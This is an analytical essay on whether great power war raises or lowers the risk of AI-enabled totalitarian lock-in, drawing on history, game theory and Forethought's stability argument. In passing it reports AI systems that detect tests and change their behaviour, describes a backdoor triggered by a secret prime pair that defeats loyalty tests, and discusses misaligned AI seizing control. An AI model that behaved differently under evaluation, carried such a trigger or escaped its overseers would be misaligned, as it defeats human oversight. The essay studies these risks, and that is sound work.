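# Great power war and the risk of totalitarian lock-in from advanced AI

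## Great power war, totalitarian rule and lock-in

A great power war is direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers, meaning states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against any rival. The most recent one, the Second World War, killed about 66 million people. It brought down Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and Imperial Japan, and left Stalin's Soviet Union in control of much of eastern Europe. Researchers who study long-run risks ask what another war on that scale, or the fear of one, would do when states also have advanced artificial intelligence. They worry, among other things, that a dictatorship could use AI to make itself impossible to remove. A war could help such a regime take power. But rival powers and lost wars have also ended many dictatorships, so it is not obvious whether war would raise or lower the risk overall.

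### Which wars count

In *War and International Politics*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2025) counts three great powers today: the United States, China and Russia. Others would list different countries. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also considers a war between China and India, since India is already the world's third-largest military spender.

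Whether any two great powers have fought each other directly since 1945 depends on which countries count as great powers. According to World Politics Review, none have, though the United States and the Soviet Union came close a couple of times and fought through proxies. But Chinese and American soldiers killed each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which makes that war an exception unless, as Mearsheimer holds, the United States and the Soviet Union were the only great powers of the period.

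Most wars are not between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state (such as Russia's in Ukraine) as a separate category. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. These wars matter here mainly because they can lead to great power war. They can draw in patrons on opposite sides, worsen relations between the great powers, and let armies test military AI.

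### Totalitarian regimes and lock-in

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control all of social life through ideology, surveillance and terror. Unlike ordinary dictators, who mostly want obedience, totalitarian rulers also want belief and send the police after people who lack it. Stalin's Soviet Union is the standard example. Another is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in just four years of rule. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to data from V-Dem, a democracy research institute, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, but far fewer attempt this kind of control.

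Lock-in means that a regime or its values will very probably persist for centuries or longer, with no realistic way to change them. No totalitarian regime has come close to this. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Communist Party ruled Russia from 1917 to 1991, and the Kim family has held North Korea since 1948. In Econlib's *what the future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan says the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they were short-lived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of lock-in, in which a regime stores a copy of one perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies so that loyalty never fades.

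Lock-in is hard for people living under a regime to recognise, because it depends on what happens in the future. China under Mao Zedong might have looked immovable in 1975, but Mao died the next year, and Deng Xiaoping soon began to let people return to fairly normal lives. A democratic constitution could also become locked in, and some people would welcome that.

### What AI adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A defence ministry with AGI could hand the work of its engineers, intelligence analysts and lawyers to software, and run as many copies as its computers allowed. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It would outperform people in weapons design, strategy and persuasion by the kind of margin that chess programs have had for decades only at chess. Rendall,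 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence if AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas need procurement and production, which take time.

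The military worry is that advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals by force or threat. American precision weapons and computing overwhelmed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, but they did not give the United States the power to disarm the Soviet Union. A state would have a decisive advantage if it could find and destroy every rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down any missiles that were left. It might never need to attack, because the threat would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a state with such a lead could keep it by forcibly stopping every other AI programme.

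In late 2026, coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, play a crucial role in AI engineering. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, and some have knowingly broken rules that their makers set. A few researchers hold that AGI is already here, and many others expect it within a decade. Governments care about AI because they expect it to bring them power. AI that did most jobs would speed up economic growth, and a larger economy can pay for a larger war. AI could also improve weapons, targeting, intelligence and logistics, and a state could win allies by sharing the benefits. *Dimensional Characterization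 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes David Sacks, as the US government's "AI and Crypto Czar", saying that "the United States must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. President Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing sees things the same way, at least so far.

### Three steps to a lasting totalitarian order

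According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian lock-in would require a totalitarian regime to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. A great power war could make each of these steps more or less likely.

Whether totalitarian rule emerges depends on what happens inside states. Governments at war conscript, censor and spy on a scale they would struggle to justify in peacetime, and some never give up those powers. A state that is losing can also break down and fall to a radical party, as Russia did in 1917. But war can also work against totalitarian rule. Fascists controlled several of the world's most powerful countries before the Second World War, and a wave of democratisation followed the Allied victory.

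Conquest is the oldest route to world domination. The Mongols at their height held about a fifth of the world's land and 30% of its people, the British Empire held about a quarter of each, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist regimes. None of these came close to controlling the whole world, and coalitions have defeated would-be conquerors, including Hitler. A regime could also achieve domination through threats. Or a totalitarian movement could take over a state that is already a great power, which requires no foreign war. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-run future.

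To entrench itself, a regime has to remove whatever might later bring it down. War most directly affects the threat from foreign enemies. A regime could end that threat by defeating every rival, but it might fall within weeks if it lost. A ruler might hope to use AI to manage the remaining threats, which are resistance at home and trouble over the succession.

Because all three steps have to happen, their probabilities multiply:

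P(lasting totalitarian order) = P(emergence) × P(domination, given emergence) × P(entrenchment, given both)

If a war doubled the first factor and halved the last, the total would not change. So even a good argument that war makes dictatorship more common is not enough to show that war makes lock-in more likely, because that depends on how war affects all three factors.

### The winner need not start as a dictatorship

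The steps can also come in a different order. A state might enter the contest for dominance as a democracy and turn totalitarian during it or after winning.

A popular view in Washington is that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024, partly on the grounds that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues accept that fear as reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* discusses the same problem under the name "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system might be able to subvert any existing political or military authority. It cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who imagine an extreme case in which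 millions of superintelligent systems help one person seize power.

I would not conclude from this that it makes no difference who leads.

A dictatorship has already taken the first step toward totalitarian lock-in, while would-be rulers in a democracy must first get around courts, elections and a free press. But those institutions developed when a coup needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

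### Before, during and after the fighting

People often use "the effect of war" to mean the effect of expecting war, of the fighting itself, or of the settlement afterwards.

The expectation of a great power war can have large effects even if no war breaks out. During the Cold War, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. In *A Great Power War Is Coming*, Drezner treats the expectation of war as one of its causes. On this view, the long peace lasted partly because elites in the great powers did not seriously think through a sustained war with each other. Drezner also sees a parallel with the late 1930s, when sanctions and embargoes made great powers fear for their access to critical resources, and their reactions contributed to the conflict.

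War kills people, destroys factories and sometimes brings down governments. The settlement that follows determines who makes the rules, and the same settlement can have both good and bad results. After 1945, the victors built international institutions around human rights and cooperation, while the Soviet Union imposed communist rule on its side of Europe.

The distinction between fear of war, the fighting itself and the settlement matters for AI because the three occur at different times and with different probabilities. Fear of a rival can shape AI programmes every year, whether or not war comes. A settlement matters only if there is a war, but it could matter enormously if the winner had superintelligence when the war ended. A policy that prevents the fighting may leave the fear in place, as nuclear deterrence did for four decades.

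### One regime or several

Lock-in could take the form of a single worldwide regime, or of several regimes, each secure in its own territory and unable to conquer the others. North Korea resembles the second case on a small scale, since one family has ruled it for more than 75 years without dominating other countries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time, with no competition from other states and with AI to help preserve it. Mearsheimer notes that great power war was impossible between 1991 and about 2017 because there was only one great power. The same would be true under a world dictatorship, so an absence of great power war is compatible with the worst outcome.

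Several entrenched regimes would need some protection from each other. Nuclear weapons might provide it, and so might AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that states could use AI to make irrevocable, credible commitments to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction. A diplomatic bargain could have a similar effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a plan in which leading democracies offer other states non-interference and a share in the benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own. That might avert a war, but it might also leave the dictators among those states in power permanently, unless reform came from within.

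Conquest is the main danger in the first form of lock-in, and a balance between strong rivals protects against it, but in the second form the same balance could keep each regime safe.

### The channels

The table lists six channels through which war, or the fear of it, could change the risk. These channels overlap. For example, a preventive war (one that a state starts now because it expects to be much weaker later) would also change who holds power at home and end in a settlement.

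| Channel | When it acts | How it could raise the risk | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Before and during war | Fear of falling behind drives a race, and one state pulls far ahead | Fighting wrecks the chip plants, power supplies and trade that AI needs |
| Preventive war | Before and during war | The attacker wins and keeps the only serious AI programme | An attack, or the fear of one, stops a state before its lead is decisive |
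| Nuclear deterrence | Throughout | Nuclear weapons shield an entrenched regime from outside attack | Rivals' nuclear forces stop any one state from ruling the world |
| Spoils of victory | After war | A totalitarian winner disarms its rivals and writes the rules | The winners remove totalitarian regimes, as the Allies did in 1945 |
| Power inside the warring states | During and after war | Leaders gain emergency powers and AI forces and keep them | Defeat or exhaustion brings the rulers down |
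| Agreements to avoid war | Before war, or instead of it | A dictator captures the body that enforces the agreement, or gains a guarantee against interference | Joint limits on AI keep any state from a decisive lead |

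## How totalitarian regimes have ended and what AI would change

Whether a war would help or hinder lock-in depends partly on what else could bring the regime down. If a dictator's heirs were going to dismantle the system anyway, an invasion would only change when it ended. 80,000 Hours mentions foreign enemies, resistance at home, succession and gradual drift in a regime's values as things that could end a regime. The importance of each has varied widely between countries.

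### Four regimes

Nazi Germany lasted from January 1933 to May 1945, and foreign armies ended it. A group of German officers tried to end it themselves by setting off a bomb beside Hitler on 20 July 1944, but he survived with minor injuries and the police arrested thousands of people. The army went on fighting until Soviet troops reached the centre of Berlin. Without the invasion, the regime would eventually have had to replace Hitler, and nobody knows how that would have gone.

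The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh in April 1975 and lost it in January 1979, two weeks after Vietnam launched a full invasion. Vietnam attacked largely because the Khmer Rouge kept raiding its border villages. It was itself a one-party communist state, so a neighbour that overthrows a totalitarian regime need not be a democracy. Cambodian officials who had fled Pol Pot's purges came back with the Vietnamese army and joined the new government. But China and Thailand helped the defeated Khmer Rouge keep fighting from the Thai border, and Khmer Rouge representatives kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years.

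The Soviet Union survived a much larger invasion. Germany attacked in June 1941, some 27 million Soviet citizens died, and Stalin ended the war more powerful than before. Stalin's death in March 1953 changed the regime. Within three years the new party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress, and the government had released most political prisoners from the camps. The country remained a dictatorship, but terror on Stalin's scale did not return. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Gorbachev relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and kept Soviet troops in their barracks when the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989. Hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.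 The coup collapsed within three days, and the union broke up in December.

North Korea's regime has survived several events that might have ended it. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, just before a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until 2011 and was succeeded by Kim Jong Un. Neither succession led to political liberalization, and Kim Jong Un had a powerful uncle executed two years after taking power.

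A ruler's death therefore does not guarantee change, but in the communist great powers it may have been the main cause of it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right. Most dictators lose power long before they would die of old age, but death is the main threat to the rule of those who cannot be overthrown. Stalin, Mao and the first two Kims all died in office.

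### What lost wars do to rulers

In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) studied every country's participation in international wars from 1816 to 1975. They found that violent regime change from inside a country was related to who started the war, who won it and how heavy the country's losses were. Their measure leaves out regimes removed by a foreign army, such as Germany's in 1945, and counts those overthrown by their own soldiers or citizens. Mussolini fell from within in July 1943, when the Fascist Grand Council voted against him two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily, and the king dismissed and arrested him.

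*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. It separates regular exits, such as electoral defeat and retirement, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations, and estimates the risk of each separately. Within a year of leaving office, about 8% of leaders who left in the regular way had suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly (41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died violently or by execution).

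Defeat in a war or crisis raised a leader's risk of irregular removal but made no clear difference to the risk of regular removal. Winning a war had no significant effect on the risk of irregular removal, although winning a crisis short of war seemed to lower it somewhat. So in the past, war has done more to unseat losers than to secure winners, but victory might do more to secure a winner that has AGI.

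The same data give reason to doubt that foreign armies can be relied on to remove dictators. Foreign forces directly removed only 43 of the leaders, while domestic forces removed more than 400. AI might take away these domestic threats, which have been the main danger to rulers.

These results call for caution for three reasons. First, a regime can outlast its leader. Khrushchev's colleagues ousted him in 1964, and the party ruled for another 27 years. Second, few of the 2,130 leaders ran totalitarian states. Third, leaders choose some of their wars, and those who already expect a coup have less to lose by fighting, so weakness at home can help cause a war as well as result from one. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 in pursuit of mutineers from his own army, and Goemans treats the invasion as an attempt to deal with a threat from inside the military. Tanzanian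 forces drove Amin out of the capital the following April.

Fear of punishment can also keep a war going. Goemans (2000) argues in *War and Punishment* that governments decide when to stop fighting partly by considering what will happen to them afterwards. This would explain why the rulers of Germany and Russia kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, turned this idea into a formal model of bargaining. In the model, a leader will concede more to keep the peace if the outcome of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office, and if losing office would not be very painful. They report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of non-democracy get into wars. If the model is right, a dictator with an AI army should be more willing to make a humiliating concession, because they would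 have little reason to fear a coup afterward. AI might then both entrench a regime and make it less likely to fight. This extrapolates from human politics, though, and it would fail if the concession invited an invasion.

### How AI could hold a regime in place

In work published by Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it is technically feasible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone is likely to build one. Their argument assumes AGI, meaning software that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but it does not require superintelligence.

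Locking in a regime with AI would start with a record of what its founders wanted. Writing is a poor way to keep that record because it leaves too much out. Nobody can now find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of a technology they never imagined. A founder with AGI could leave behind a mind instead. It might be a digital copy of the founder's own brain, if anyone learns to make one, or an AI that had spent a long time talking through hard cases with the founder. Later officials could then ask the stored mind about new dilemmas.

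The mind has to survive without changing. Computer memory occasionally flips a 0 to a 1, and over thousands of years such errors would add up. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a given 0 or 1 has an independent 1% chance of going wrong between one check and the next. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail:

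P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and it falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient codes achieve the same with less storage. Computers can protect calculations in the same way by running each stage several times and passing on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then needs a number of steps proportional to w × log(w), which is feasible even when w is enormous. This assumes that errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre, so the regime would also need copies in many places.

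Then it needs AI systems that carry out those wishes. Getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Forethought argues that the problem would be easier for a regime with no serious rivals. Human-level systems would be enough, and a rough match to the founder's values might do, since the alternative is to trust generations of human successors. The regime could also ban competing AI, which would let it use safety methods that are far too slow or expensive for anyone in a race.

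An AI that can be copied perfectly can still change through experience. An AI police chief has to learn about new people and new tricks, and what it learns might shift its goals. The regime could replace old systems with fresh copies, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. It could also have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and simulate a crisis to see which ones stay loyal. Before an important decision, it could start several untouched copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their answers. If some argument kept corrupting its systems, the regime could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy or all technological change.

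Finally, AI would take over the jobs the regime depends on. In August 1991 the Soviet coup plotters had tanks and troops, but too few people were willing to use them. An AI soldier that shared the regime's goals would not refuse. If AI also ran the farms, power stations and tax offices, a general strike would achieve very little. Forethought distinguishes coups that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow from revolts that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. Loyal AI in the supporters' roles would rule out the first kind, and revolts of the second kind would fail if the regime were strong enough relative to its opponents.

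The study considers the cost of giving every person a full-time AI minder. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, one minder would cost $87,600 a year, and minders for 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years at the fastest rate, a minder would cost under $300 a year, but at the slowest it would still cost over $14,000. Constant surveillance of everyone therefore depends on much cheaper chips or a much richer world, and AGI could bring about both.

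A regime could probably stay in power with less control. According to Forethought, a dominant institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. It might not even need to censor people who could not threaten it. That would be a strange kind of totalitarianism, since past totalitarian regimes cared very much about what people believed.

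### Where the argument could fail

The study expresses more confidence about storing information and fending off disruption than about alignment and drift. It reports no known convincing objection to total stability, but acknowledges that it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because lasting that long there is compatible with complete stagnation.

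Loyalty tests may not work, because AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Forethought replies that testers as capable as the system would notice the same clues and could remove them. But a disloyal system might also wait for a signal that no tester can produce. For example, a saboteur could multiply two very large prime numbers and design an AI to behave perfectly until someone showed it those primes. It can be practically impossible for testers to recover the primes, even if they know the product. Forethought suggests supervising any system that meets an unprecedented input and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty, but it is unclear whether researchers will be able to read them well enough.

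Shared faults are harder to deal with than random ones. Majority voting works because copies usually go wrong in different ways, but a design flaw would be present in all of them. If every officer in an AI police force were a copy of the same model, a hacker who found one weakness could turn the whole force against the regime at once. Human officers, though less obedient, don't all share the same weakness. Forethought is most uncertain about cybersecurity among the threats to a dominant institution, because centralised power might make a single attack far more damaging.

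If the AI systems escaped the dictator's control, people would not necessarily be freed, because the systems might go on ruling in pursuit of their own goals. According to the study, this would be more likely than a return to ordinary politics if people build ever more capable AI without solving alignment.

The regime also has to survive the transition to AI. Until machines do all the essential work, the ruler depends on people who can see that AI will replace them, including the engineers who build and test it. They may not want to make themselves dispensable. But a ruler does not have to secure a million years of stability at once. Forethought describes a gradual process in which a regime first secures itself for a few decades, then uses that time to secure itself for a few hundred years. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology could also help a regime's opponents, for instance by making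 it easier for resistance movements to share information.

The claim about millions of years assumes world dominance, the assumption that matters most for war. It applies to an institution that most of the world's major powers have agreed to set up and arm, or that already has uncontested military and economic superiority. For a regime with strong rivals, Forethought claims only that AI could keep it faithful to its goals until something external stopped it.

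### Are foreign rivals the main check left?

If AI can prevent revolts, solve the succession problem and stop drift, then other countries look like the main thing that could still end a totalitarian regime. A simple model shows how much could depend on them. Suppose that a regime faces a constant yearly risk h_foreign of falling to outsiders and a constant yearly risk h_internal of falling to revolt, succession or drift. Its chance of lasting for T years is then

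P(survival for T years) = e^(−(h_foreign + h_internal) × T)

As an illustration with invented numbers, a regime that faces a 1% annual risk of being ended by foreign causes and a 3% risk of being ended by internal ones has about a 2% chance of lasting a century. If AI removes the internal risk, that chance rises to 37%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 1 in 22,000. If the foreign risk also fell, to 0.01% a year, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

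Even a modest threat from abroad is enough to prevent lock-in if it persists. But real risks change over time, and a regime that felt safe at home could put more effort into reducing foreign threats.

On Caplan's argument, foreign rivals can also undermine a totalitarian regime without invading it. According to Forethought, he holds that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously richer and happier. Rivals can also push a government to adopt technology it has suppressed. Japan had almost completely suppressed firearms during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Foreign competition also bears on Caplan's other point, about succession. Gorbachev became Soviet leader because older men had died, and he pushed for reform partly because the Soviet economy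 was falling behind the West's. If other countries had not been ahead, the party might still have chosen him but seen no need for reform. Caplan therefore fears a totalitarian world government more than any number of separate dictatorships.

AI might weaken part of this mechanism. An AI official would have no reason to envy shoppers in another country, and a regime that no longer depended on human officials could survive their loss of faith. But the pressure to keep up with rivals would remain, and it would interfere with the methods that are supposed to keep the AI loyal. A regime with strong rivals could not ban better AI abroad, spend decades examining each new system before using it, or stop technological change. It would have to keep putting new systems into its army because its rivals were doing the same, and something could go wrong with every upgrade. Rivals would therefore threaten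 the regime from outside and also make it harder for the regime to remove the internal causes of collapse.

That makes the case for rivals stronger than the simple inference suggests, but the historical record weakens it. Hitler and Pol Pot both attacked their neighbours before their neighbours destroyed them. Nobody invaded the Soviet Union to stop the Great Terror of 1937–38, or China to stop the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Foreign powers have mostly defeated totalitarian regimes because those regimes attacked other countries, not because of how they ruled their own people. A regime that stayed inside its borders and used AI only on its own people might never give another great power a strong enough reason to fight it.

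### Orwell's three powers

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a world in which rival states make totalitarian rule more secure. Three great powers, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight an endless war in shifting alliances, but no two of them can together conquer the third. They fight mainly over a belt of territory that none of them holds for long, and they have stopped using their atomic bombs.

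The explanation comes from a forbidden book inside the novel, which lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose confidence in their right to rule. The stalemate prevents conquest. The war helps prevent much of the rest by using up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and independent, and by giving the rulers a permanent excuse for hardship and fear. Citizens almost never meet foreigners, so they don't learn that people on the other side live in much the same way.

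Orwell's scenario is consistent with Caplan's argument. Caplan's mechanism requires at least one country where life is visibly better, and people inside the dictatorship must be able to find out about it. Orwell's three powers are all totalitarian and keep their people ignorant. Having several states is therefore not enough to keep dictatorships fragile. Their fragility also depends on what the other states are like and how much news of them gets through. The Cold War also had rival blocs and a long military stalemate, but millions of people in the Soviet bloc could listen to Western radio.

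Orwell's arrangement also looks hard to maintain. A power that discovered a decisive new weapon would have a strong reason to use it, and the novel avoids this problem by having scientific progress almost stop. That could not happen among states racing to build better AI unless they all agreed to stop or reached the limits of what was possible. The novel is not evidence that such a balance could last, but it illustrates how rival states could keep each other in check, in the sense of preventing world conquest, without helping each other's subjects.

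### North Korea and the nuclear shield

In his 1945 essay *You and the Atomic Bomb*, Orwell wondered what life would be like inside a state that was unconquerable and in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. North Korea is the closest real example.

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces captured Pyongyang and advanced towards the Chinese border. The North Korean regime would probably have ended then if China, a rival of the United States, had not sent in its army. The fighting stopped with an armistice in 1953, but there was no peace treaty, and the government has kept the country on a war footing ever since. China's intervention shows that rivalry between countries can keep a dictatorship in power as well as remove one, as when Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

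North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. An invader would now risk losing Seoul or Tokyo, and perhaps an American city, to remove a government that poses a much smaller threat if left alone. Libya's experience probably strengthened the Kims' determination to keep the bomb. Muammar Gaddafi gave up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air power.

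Nuclear weapons cannot fully explain the North Korean regime's survival. It had already lasted more than half a century before its first nuclear test, with a Chinese alliance and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. It has also had to work hard at problems that nuclear weapons don't solve, such as keeping out South Korean films and music. These still get in, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing them, so the Kims evidently think Caplan's mechanism still works.

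The Soviet Union is a clearer example of the limits of nuclear deterrence. It had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, but they were useless to a party whose own people had stopped obeying it. AI officials and soldiers are supposed to solve this problem by continuing to obey. A regime that had them as well as nuclear weapons would be safe from both invaders and its own army, without having to conquer anybody.

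A totalitarian regime would find it hard to keep its AI loyal and its missiles safe at the same time. It would want to change as little as possible so that the AI stayed loyal, but it would have to keep changing to protect the missiles from rivals with ever better sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons.

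## How the prospect of war speeds or slows AI development

A government that expects to fight another great power has strong reasons to speed up its AI programme. The war could then wreck the factories, power supplies and trade that the programme needs. The risk of lock-in depends most on how these effects change the gap in AI between rivals. A totalitarian regime with a lead of several years might be able to conquer other countries, though a lead of a few weeks probably would not be enough.

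### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when a state arms to defend itself and its rival, unable to tell that the purpose is defensive, arms in response. Both can end up poorer and in more danger even if neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, as with a border fortress, which cannot be used to invade.

AI is close to the worst case. A model that can find security holes in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often misleading. During the Cold War, American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs. A photograph of a data centre shows its size but not how good its software is. Governments therefore have to guess at their rivals' capabilities,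 and one that guesses too low may be overtaken.

Even a proposal to slow AI development can look to a rival like a bid for dominance. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks keeping chips from China makes it safer for democracies to slow down, but to Beijing the plan looks like an attempt to hold China back while the United States stays ahead.

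### The case for a democratic lead

People who argue for racing to build superintelligence fear what a dictatorship might do if it got there first. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, American-led forces with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A dictator with that lead could conquer other countries and rule them permanently, so even a modest chance of this would justify great effort to prevent it.

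Aschenbrenner prefers free societies because, he argues, nobody knows what the right values are, and free societies are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. His preference therefore does not depend on American values being correct.

A lead could also make AI development safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, which a country two months ahead would not dare to do. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He therefore argues that the United States should get well ahead and use its position to set safety rules for everyone, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation.

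Amodei has made a similar argument for several years. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he hoped that democracies could turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991". In a January 2026 essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also argued in that essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

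Critics doubt that a Chinese lead would mean Chinese domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy, alliances and logistics. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI. An American lead might prevent a totalitarian regime from ruling the world, but the regime could still entrench itself at home, so the lead would not help the Chinese people much unless the United States was willing to intervene.

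### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against every state's interests, including the likely winner's. For much of the argument, they grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, and that a rival is likely to race for it.

They describe the race advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The table shows how they revise the payoffs to one state. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

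| Outcome | Race advocates' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A two-sided race is less valuable because haste would make several catastrophes more likely. Misaligned AI could take control, or a small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could also overwhelm institutions, or people could gradually hand power to machines without anyone intending it. Alignment research addresses only misaligned AI, and a race would make it less effective. If new models arrived twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study and use each one. Testing whether a system is dangerous also does little good if competition keeps its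 developer from stopping.

The paper puts a lower value on racing alone because the winner might not get far enough ahead. A state might be able to dominate rivals whose AI is fifteen generations behind, but not rivals only one generation behind. Rivals could also catch up by stealing a model. The paper puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no government would have the advantage.

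Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But their final payoffs still slightly favour it, since a state that races does just as well if its rival holds back and better if its rival races. Their conclusion needs a further claim, which they also defend: that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose that the rival races with probability q if this state races, and with probability r if it doesn't. With the payoffs in the last column,

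value of racing = 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q

value of restraint = 3(1 − r) + 0r = 3 − 3r

Restraint is better if r is less than two-thirds of q. If the rival would almost certainly respond to a race by racing (q = 0.9), restraint is better as long as it brings the rival's chance of racing (r) below 60%. With the race advocates' payoffs, r would have to be below about 27%. The exact thresholds mean little, because the payoffs are only rankings, but they show that much of the disagreement is about how strongly Chinese decisions depend on American ones.

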